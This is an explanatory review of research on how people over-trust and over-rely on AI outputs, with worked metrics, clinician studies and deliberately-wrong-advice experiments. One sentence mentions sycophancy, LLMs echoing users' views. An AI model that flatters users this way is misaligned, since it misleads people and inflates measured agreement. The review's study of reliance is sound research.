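# Measuring over-trust in AI and dependency on it: how to tell when people accept outputs without checking

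## What do over-trust, over-reliance and dependency mean?

Over-trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that an AI system is more reliable than it is for the task at hand. Researchers distinguish it from over-reliance, which is an action, such as adopting a wrong answer, and from dependency, which is a lasting habit of leaving a kind of work to AI. Research on trust and reliance developed around autopilots and industrial control rooms, and much of it now takes place in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. This research matters to anyone who runs an AI service because a system's accuracy doesn't show what people do with its wrong answers.

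*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which lawyers unknowingly submitted a court brief citing six cases that a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT) had invented. Searching a case-law database for any one of the six would have revealed the problem. The brief shows that the lawyers adopted wrong output, and it strongly suggests that nobody looked the cases up. It doesn't show what they believed about the tool in general or whether they could still do the research themselves.

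### Attitude, act, process and pattern

Trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The paper places trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of this sequence, the observable act of adopting an output or leaving work to the system.

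Over-reliance is an act, and identifying it requires a standard for how much reliance is appropriate. Ibrahim and colleagues give the common definition of over-reliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Researchers can score the first against a known right answer, but the second requires a view about what people ought to do for themselves. Researchers who disagree about that will report different amounts of over-reliance from the same behaviour.

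Unchecked acceptance means using an output without consulting any independent evidence, whether the output is right or wrong. Asking the same assistant "are you sure?" does not count as checking, because the second reply may repeat the first one's error.

Dependency is a pattern over time. Ibrahim and colleagues call it overdependence and describe it as replacing one's own judgement, learning and autonomy with algorithmic processes. They describe over-reliance as a failure in a single instance. The two can reinforce each other, but each can also occur alone. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, makes a similar distinction. It describes dependence as repeated, functional use that may reduce independent thinking over time, while over-reliance concerns how people evaluate and act on outputs, however often they use the tool.

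An imaginary clerk at a housing office, who answers tenants' questions about notice periods, shows how these come apart.

- She believes that the assistant never errs on tenancy law, but her office forbids staff to use it. She over-trusts it and does not rely on it at all.
- She thinks poorly of the assistant, has forty letters to answer by noon, and pastes in its answers anyway. She relies on it without trusting it.
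- The answers she pasted happen to be right. She has accepted them unchecked, and she has adopted nothing wrong.
- She opens the statute, misreads it, and sends out the assistant's wrong figure. This is over-reliance by the first half of the definition, even though she checked.
- For two years she lets the assistant draft every letter and compares each one carefully with the statute. No error goes out, but she can no longer write such a letter herself. That is dependency without over-reliance on any wrong answer.

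### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on automation. In a 1997 article, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people go wrong with automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

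Lee and See asked how trust leads people to rely on automation too much or too little. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In another, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. Lee and See define over-trust as poor calibration in which trust exceeds what the system can do. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone whose confidence barely changes between a system's strong tasks and its weak ones has poor resolution, even if their average confidence is about right.

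Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other available evidence. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates worked through simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that displayed alerts and recommended actions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate.

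The aid gave no alert on six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. The aid made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted on six other events, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

Afterwards the students estimated, on average, that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%, so they had over-relied on a system that they under-trusted. They gave the estimate after the trials, when the aid's mistakes may have been fresh in their minds, so it is an imperfect record of what they believed in the moment. But they had known from the start which evidence was better. They also responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, against 84 for the others, who worked without the aid, so a person can over-rely on a system and still benefit from it.

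Skitka considered two explanations for the errors of commission. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look and discount it. Only the first is unchecked acceptance, and counting errors does not show which one occurred. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that both novices and experts become complacent, meaning that they monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. It also found that simple practice did not cure this.

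### What changes with language models

Skitka's aid gave one instruction at a time, and each was right or wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about fifty papers, points out that most research on reliance assumes this kind of task, where the researcher knows the correct answer and every output is either fully right or fully wrong. LLMs produce open-ended text that often meets neither condition.

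Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between options A and B. An older system would have recommended one of them. An LLM may argue for both, decline to choose, or recommend A for reasons of uneven quality. If the person adopts the LLM's argument and then picks B, whether she relied on the LLM depends on which part of the reply is being measured. People can rely on a topic, a sentence or a single figure while rejecting the rest of the same reply.

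Reliance is also harder to identify in a conversation. In the older experiments, the advice arrived at one clear moment, so a researcher could compare the person before and after. A long conversation has no clear before and after. An early reply may shape how the user frames her next question, and by the time she decides, it is hard to separate her contribution from the assistant's.

Some questions, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage, have no agreed answer, so researchers can't measure over-trust by counting the wrong answers people accept. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system, and that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make them scrutinize its reasoning less. A person may therefore rely on an argument she never examined, even if she has no reason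 to regret the choice she makes.

According to Passi and colleagues, checking long, fluent output takes effort, and users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that dependency on LLMs may wear down the abilities people need to notice the models' errors. People who rely on a calculator may lose only their mental arithmetic, and the calculator is highly reliable. LLMs take over writing, reasoning and judgement, and are not yet reliable across all of these. Confirming this risk would require long-term measurement.

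### Why agreement is the wrong number

The easiest thing to count is how often people accept an AI's answers, but this rate doesn't show how many wrong answers they accept. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and two users each accept 90% of the answers. The first accepts exactly the 900 right ones. The second chooses 900 at random, so she can expect to accept 810 right answers and 90 wrong ones.

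| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only what is right | 900 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Accepts at random | 810 | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Accepts every wrong answer | 800 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

The last row is the worst case, because 90% agreement is consistent with people accepting any number of the wrong answers, from none to all 100.

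Agreement is no better as a measure of over-trust in the strict sense. The random user may believe, correctly, that the assistant is right nine times in ten, so her trust is well calibrated on average. But she cannot tell the good answers from the bad, and no average will reveal that. Agreement also includes every case in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. And because LLMs tend to echo a user's views (sycophancy), a high agreement rate may mean that the assistant followed the person.

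Some researchers record a person's own answer first, then count how often the person changes it to match the AI's. This "switch fraction" excludes cases where the two answers already matched, but it does not show whether the change was for the better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, and concludes that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

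### Why trust questionnaires predict so little

Researchers can instead ask people how much they trust the system, but the answers predict behavior poorly, even though they record attitudes fairly well. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, and found that the average correlation between them across people was "quite low". By "dependence" they mean the act of relying on the system, not a lasting pattern. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use did.

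Recent work with conversational AI mostly supports treating trust and reliance as separate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust and found that only trust in the assistant's competence predicted reliance, with a coefficient of 0.209. The coefficient for participants' stance before the conversation was more than twice as large, at 0.479.

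The strongest link between questionnaire answers and behaviour is in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice. One participant's explanation fits the standard account: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Trust does matter, then, but the scale accounted for 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared).

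Reliance depends on circumstances as well as trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation but don't use it because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators complete simulator tasks. Neither general nor momentary trust predicted their use of automation, but a higher workload made them follow its prompts more. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, though it was large enough to show the effect of workload. Embarrassment can matter too. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used AI heavily even though they distrusted it, and avoided human experts, whom they trusted, for fear of appearing incompetent.

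Questionnaires also usually ask for one judgement of the whole system, whereas reliance happens case by case. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between a person's general propensity to trust and their reliance. It proposes a finer test that compares the trust people report after one problem with their willingness to switch answers on the next. Asking after each problem may well strengthen the correlation, but reported trust would still predict only how often someone follows the AI, and that did not distinguish the users in the table.

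Researchers can measure three aspects of people's conduct: wrong answers accepted, checks omitted, and dependency over time. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes most current research as relying on outcomes such as the number of wrong answers accepted, which requires tasks with known right answers. Omitted checks are a measure of process, so researchers can look for them even when the output was correct, but only if checking leaves a trace, and often it doesn't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations, warns that the records show what users typed next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. For example, a clerk who looks up a statute in a book appears the same in the log as one who doesn't. Measuring dependency over time requires returning to the same people and,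 at some point, watching them work without the AI.

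## How is over-reliance counted when the right answer is known?

Accepted wrong answers are the simplest of these three things to count when the right answers are known. But researchers divide the count by different totals, so one person's behaviour can produce an over-reliance rate of 70%, 60% or 18%. The rates differ mostly because each measure has a different way of treating the answer the person would have given without the AI.

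### Two answers to every case

Most recent experiments use a two-stage design. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists who study advice call this a judge–advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI affected the result or it would have occurred anyway.

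Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose the housing clerk has to decide whether each of 200 notices to quit is valid. On her own she gets 120 right (60%), and the AI gets 160 right (80%). The table shows what happens when she sees the AI's answers, and what three schools of measurement call each outcome.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
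|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 90 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 18 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
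| Wrong | Right | Right | 49 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 21 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional view compares only the AI's answer with the final one, ignoring the first column. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses only the cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues published the same year, names all eight outcomes according to how the AI affected the decision and whether the result was good. Its terms can mislead, because "beneficial over-reliance" describes someone who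 corrected her own mistake by following the AI, which is a success under the other two views.

The clerk never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, so two of the rows are empty. She finishes with 151 right answers, or 75.5%, which is much better than she did alone. But she would have reached 80% by copying the AI every time. If she had always chosen correctly between her own answer and the AI's, she would have reached 95%, missing only the ten cases that both got wrong.

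### Counting changes of mind

The clerk's final answer matches the AI's in 167 of the 200 cases, an agreement fraction of 0.835, but in 100 of those cases she had chosen the same answer before seeing the AI's. In the 100 cases where they first disagreed, she switched to the AI's answer 67 times, a switch fraction of 0.67. Of those switches, 49 improved her answer and 18 made it worse.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

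weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. On a yes/no question only 0 and 1 are possible, so the clerk's average over the cases where she and the AI disagreed is again 0.67. When the first guess already matches the advice, the formula divides by zero.

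It can also give extreme values when the first answer is close but not equal to the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar. One participant guessed 600, saw advice of 544, and changed the guess to 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. The researchers excluded weights above 5 or below −5. Even when the weight isn't extreme, it measures only how far someone moved towards the advice, not whether they ended up closer to the truth.

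### The ten cases she already had wrong

The plain over-reliance rate is the share of the wrong AI answers a person saw that they gave as their final answer. The AI was wrong in 40 cases, and the clerk's final answer was wrong in 28 of them, so her rate is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70.

But in ten of those 28 cases, she was wrong before she saw the AI's answer, and the plain rate counts them as if the AI had misled her. This is a problem when researchers compare people who differ in skill. A trainee who starts out wrong in 28 of the 40 cases and keeps her right answer in the other 12 has a rate of 0.70. So does a specialist who starts out right in all 40 and abandons her answer in 28. Their rates are the same even though the trainee needs to learn more tenancy law and the specialist needs a reason to trust her own judgement.

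Schemmer and colleagues' two measures deal with this by using only the cases where following the AI and keeping the first answer lead to different results:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all those where she was wrong and the AI was right. For the clerk it is 49 ÷ 70, or 0.70.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which she keeps her right answer, out of all those where she was right and the AI was wrong. For the clerk it is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.40.

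A perfect score on both measures is 1. In this example, RAIR equals the plain over-reliance rate only by coincidence. Subtracting RSR from 1 gives the rate of one form of over-reliance. Here that rate is 0.60, which means that when the clerk was right and the AI was wrong, she gave up her answer six times in ten.

Using two measures makes it possible to see when a change improves only one of them. Casolin and colleagues report that Schemmer's group found that showing people which features of a case had influenced the AI raised RAIR, meaning they were better at accepting good advice, but made no significant difference to RSR, their ability to resist bad advice. Casolin and colleagues compared several styles of explanation with 274 participants and found that none improved either measure. Explanations that included examples of similar cases were associated with more reliance on wrong recommendations,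 even though they seemed to make the AI easier to understand.

Leaving out the ten cases also has drawbacks. The clerk may have been unsure about some of them, and she may have skipped rechecking the statute because the AI agreed with her. RSR doesn't count this, because her answer didn't change. The tenants also received ten wrong decisions, whoever made the mistake first. The plain rate is the right measure of how many of the AI's errors get past an organization's staff, while RSR is better for finding out how many errors the AI caused.

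RSR also rests on few cases. The clerk's 0.40 comes from 30 of her 200 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.58 if the cases are independent. More accurate AI leaves even fewer cases. A system that is right 98% of the time would make four mistakes in 200 cases, and any that the clerk might also get wrong on her own wouldn't count. This is one reason experimenters often insert errors on purpose.

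### Less over-reliance, or just less reliance?

Someone can improve her RSR by ignoring the AI altogether, which would bring her RAIR down to zero. Bo and colleagues therefore introduced an appropriate reliance ratio, which compares how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)

For the clerk this is 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or 1.17. A ratio of 1 would mean she followed the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong. She is only slightly better than that, which the other measures don't make obvious. But the ratio doesn't show how much she relies on the AI overall. A colleague who followed right advice 7% of the time and wrong advice 6% would also score 1.17, while hardly using the system.

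Bo and colleagues used the ratio to test three ways of making people more careful with an LLM's advice. They recruited 400 people who do short paid tasks online and gave each of them two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two jars of beans to estimate. For each one, participants answered, read advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out what the advice recommended.

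On the logic questions, the results were as follows.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Highlighting and implicit answers also seemed to make them less likely to follow right advice, but those declines were not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly raised the ratio, and none of the changes did so on the bean-counting task. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures reduce over-reliance but generally fail to make reliance more appropriate.

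The reminder's success may be a fluke, because it rests on two logic questions and a p-value of 0.04 in a study with many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also expect that a fixed warning may stop working once people have seen it often enough to ignore it.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had decided well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

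The study also shows how much a score can depend on definitions. For the jars, the researchers had to decide how far someone must move towards the advice to count as relying on it. Three definitions, applied to the same estimates from the group that saw the advice alone, gave different rates of following bad advice: 85% if any noticeable movement counted, 61% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

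The logic questions raise a different difficulty because each had five options. A participant could start with one wrong answer, see the AI recommend another, and switch. Schemmer's formula excludes such cases because the first answer was wrong. Bo and colleagues count them as over-reliance, reasoning that the advice didn't improve the answer and the participant would have learned more by thinking for herself. By the same logic, they credit a participant with self-reliance if she keeps her own wrong answer when the AI recommends a different wrong one. Participants were right only 36% of the time before they saw any advice, so these cases were common. An RSR from this study therefore measures something different from an RSR from a yes/no task.

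### Odds ratios

The dominance view uses the same outcomes but compares them as odds. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it happens divided by the number where it doesn't. The measure that Cabitza and colleagues call automation bias divides the odds that the person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one by the odds that she keeps it:

(18 ÷ 182) ÷ (12 ÷ 188) = 1.55

A value above 1 means that wrong advice misled the clerk more often than she resisted it, which happens whenever RSR is below 0.5. A matching ratio for under-reliance compares the odds that she rejects right advice with the odds that she takes it:

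(21 ÷ 179) ÷ (49 ÷ 151) = 0.36

The 2023 paper called this "detrimental algorithmic aversion", and the same group now calls it self-anchoring bias. At 0.36, the clerk accepts correct advice considerably more often than she rejects it.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), prefer these ratios to RAIR and RSR, partly because odds ratios are widely used in statistics and partly because the formula uses the whole sample (200 cases here, compared with 30 for RSR). The second argument is weak because the other 170 cases contain no information about what the clerk does when she is right and the AI is wrong. If she worked through another 1,800 notices that both she and the AI got right, the ratio would move from 1.55 to 1.50, though we would have learned nothing more about how she responds to wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval for her ratio, by a standard approximation,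 is about 0.7 to 3.3, so these data can't establish that she gives in more often than she holds out.

The name also implies more than the calculation shows, because the ratio would be the same if the clerk had reread each of the 18 notices carefully and been persuaded by the AI's mistaken argument.

### What researchers report, and whom they test

In their review, Raees and Papangelis counted how many of the 22 studies used each measure. Here are their counts beside the clerk's scores. They did not count the last two measures separately.

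| Measure | Calculation for the clerk | Score | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 151 ÷ 200 | 0.755 | 16 |
| Plain over-reliance | 28 ÷ 40 | 0.70 | 13 |
| RAIR | 49 ÷ 70 | 0.70 | 10 |
| RSR | 12 ÷ 30 | 0.40 | 9 |
| Agreement fraction | 167 ÷ 200 | 0.835 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 67 ÷ 100 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Plain under-reliance | 21 ÷ 160 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 61 ÷ 100 | 0.61 | 5 |
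| Weight of advice | 67 ÷ 100 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 0.70 ÷ 0.60 | 1.17 | – |
| Odds ratio for automation bias | (18 ÷ 182) ÷ (12 ÷ 188) | 1.55 | – |

Final accuracy is the most common measure, and it can improve while all the measures of over-reliance get worse. If the clerk copied every answer, her plain over-reliance rate would rise to 1 and her RSR would fall to 0, the worst possible scores, but her accuracy would improve from 75.5% to 80%. Whether copying would be sensible depends on what she could have known at the time, and judging that requires a standard of rational choice, which none of these formulas contains.

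Two papers can also use the same name for different formulas. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. The clerk's score is then 18 ÷ 100, or 0.18, compared with 0.70 under the traditional calculation. Anyone comparing over-reliance scores from two papers has to check the denominators first.

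The choice of participants also limits these studies. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies tested laypeople or crowdworkers, and classify only one as having tested people who work in the field concerned. In 45% of the studies, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. A crowdworker who has never judged a loan application has little reason to prefer her own answer to the AI's, so her results may be a poor guide to how a loan officer would use it.

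### What clinicians did

Campagner and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on experts by reanalysing four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final diagnosis. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples they describe add up to 314 people. About 12,000 of the decisions come from the endoscopy experiment.

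| Task | Clinicians | Agreement with the AI | Influence index | Odds ratio for automation bias | Odds ratio for self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |

The paper's influence index measures how much the AI changed people's answers. It is the agreement between the final diagnosis and the AI's, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, minus the same figure for the first diagnosis. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the clerk's answers and in the AI's, her index is 0.67.

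The X-ray and MRI studies show why this is useful. Agreement was almost identical, at 0.72 and 0.71, but the orthopaedists reading X-rays had the highest influence index and the radiologists reading MRI scans had an index of zero. The radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time, so they mostly agreed already. The radiologists changed only 6% of their diagnoses, and when the AI could have corrected them, they usually rejected its advice.

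The automation-bias ratio was far below 1 in all four studies. The overall ratio of 0.19 implies that clinicians kept a right diagnosis roughly five times in six when the AI contradicted it. The clerk, with a ratio of 1.55, kept a right answer only two times in five. In Bo and colleagues' study, crowdworkers who saw the unmodified advice rejected it 44% of the time when it was wrong. The comparison is rough because the formulas and tasks differ, but it suggests that findings about over-reliance among crowdworkers may not carry over to specialists.

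Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (*Calibrating Reliance*, 2026) pooled data from the same group of experiments and reached a similar conclusion. When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians adopted its answer 28% of the time. The researchers argue that safety work has focused too much on over-reliance, because in most of their studies clinicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

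They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts the cases where the person rightly followed or rejected the AI, and tries to include those where the two agreed from the start. When both were right, the case counts as a success only if the person became more confident, and when both were wrong, only if she became less confident. This is a serious attempt to deal with the ten cases that RSR ignores, since a clinician who starts to doubt a shared mistake may still discover it.

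Confidence can outweigh everything else in the score. The clerk has 61 successes in the cases where she and the AI first disagreed. Depending on how her confidence changed in the other 100 cases, her score could be anything from 0.31 to 0.81. On the scale that Cabitza and colleagues suggest, the same answers could therefore rate anywhere from "fair" to "excellent". The formula also counts a radiologist's right diagnosis as a failure if she was already completely confident, because her confidence can't rise any further.

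There are other reasons to doubt the score. When Campagner and colleagues adjusted it for chance, they found that clinicians did worse than chance in three of the four studies, even though the clinicians made fewer errors with the AI's help in all four. The group's two papers also give different unadjusted scores, 0.52 and 0.17, for what appears to be the same ECG study, with 21 participants and 20 traces.

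Publishing the eight counts would avoid most of these problems, because readers could calculate whichever measure they preferred. Raees and Papangelis suggest that researchers could standardize their measures around cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's is correct, but not both. That would make studies easier to compare, but the standard figures would omit shared mistakes like the clerk's ten.

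### When nobody records a first answer

Outside the laboratory, people usually ask the AI before they have settled on an answer, and often before they have thought about the question, so the service has no record of a first answer. Without one, nobody can calculate the switch fraction, the weight of advice, RAIR, RSR or anything built from them. If the right answers are available, an operator can still calculate final accuracy and the plain rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, but these measures can't separate the AI's influence from the user's own mistakes.

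An operator who asked users to answer before seeing the AI's advice would change how they behave. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering alone first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few interventions that improved reliance in the studies they reviewed. Over-reliance measured with the two-stage design is therefore probably lower than it would be among people who go straight to the AI.

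Giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may also make clinicians stubborn, because changing it means admitting a mistake, if only to themselves. All the clinicians in these experiments gave their own diagnosis first, so the procedure may explain some of their resistance to good advice. The results are therefore weaker evidence that under-reliance is the larger danger in clinics where the AI's reading appears on the screen first.

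Dropping the first answer creates a bias in the other direction. Bo and colleagues chose two stages partly because crowdworkers who see the advice with the question have little reason to engage with the task, which can inflate measured over-reliance. Neither procedure reproduces the situation of someone making a real decision with an assistant already open.

If a comparison group works without the AI, as in Skitka's flight experiment, nobody has to answer twice. Suppose a second group of equally skilled clerks judges the same 200 notices without AI. On the 40 notices that the AI gets wrong, they would make about 10 mistakes each, while clerks with the AI would make about 28. The AI therefore added 18 errors, which matches the number of times the clerk in the example switched from right to wrong. This method gives only an average, so it can't show which clerks are being misled or on which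 notices. It also requires cases where someone already knows that the AI is wrong, and a live service seldom has many.

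## What do experiments with deliberately wrong answers show?

A live service seldom has many cases where someone already knows the AI is wrong, so experimenters create them. Some edit the AI's answers or instruct it to give wrong ones. Others look for questions the model reliably gets wrong on its own.

Experimenters use deliberately wrong answers partly because an AI's natural errors are scarce, and partly because those errors tend to fall on hard questions, which people also get wrong without help. If people do badly when the AI is wrong, the advice may have misled them, or the questions may just be difficult. Choosing at random which questions get a wrong answer removes this ambiguity, because the two sets of questions are then equally hard on average. It also separates the effect of consulting an AI from the quality of its advice. Following an assistant that is nearly always right is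 usually sensible, so experimenters learn little from it about how carefully people judge what they read.

### Puzzles with a tempting mistake

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave used reworded questions so that people wouldn't recognize them.

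Beside each puzzle, participants could choose to open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and were free to reject its answer. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation, so about half of its answers were wrong.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 238 could use an AI chat and 121 worked alone. When participants opened the chat, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

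These percentages cover only the trials on which participants chose to open the chat. They opened it on 54.4% of trials with right advice and 52.8% of trials with wrong advice. People probably open a chat more often when they are stuck or already trust AI, and either would also make them more likely to accept the answer. Shaw and Nave found that participants who scored higher on trust in AI used the chat more and followed more of its wrong answers, although they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles. People who left the chat closed might have rejected its advice far more often if they had read it.

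Comparing whole groups avoids this selection problem, because chance decided who had the chat and which answers were wrong.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, right advice | 71.0% |
| AI available, wrong advice | 31.5% |

Access to wrong advice lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. This effect is much smaller than one might expect from the 79.8%, partly because participants left the chat closed nearly half the time. The wrong advice also repeated a mistake people were already inclined to make, and those without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

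If the chat affected answers only when participants opened it, wrong advice raised the error rate on those trials by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So of every 80 wrong answers that participants adopted, roughly 27 replaced a right answer, and the other 53 came from people who would probably have missed the puzzle anyway. By the same calculation, right advice raised the success rate by about 46 points.

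Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, when participants consulted wrong advice, they classified 73% of the trials as surrender. But they classified trials by the final answer, so someone who worked through a puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then saw the same answer in the chat would count as having surrendered.

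Access to the chat also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Chat users' confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

### When people can say "I don't know"

Some people who adopt a wrong answer had no answer of their own beforehand. Measures such as RSR count only people whose first answer was right, so they leave this group out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this group in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by letting participants decline to answer.

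The researchers ran five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

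Participants in the AI groups could choose whether to see advice on each question, except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. The first experiment (1a) used the live model, and the others used answers recorded from it. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | People | Payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
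|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

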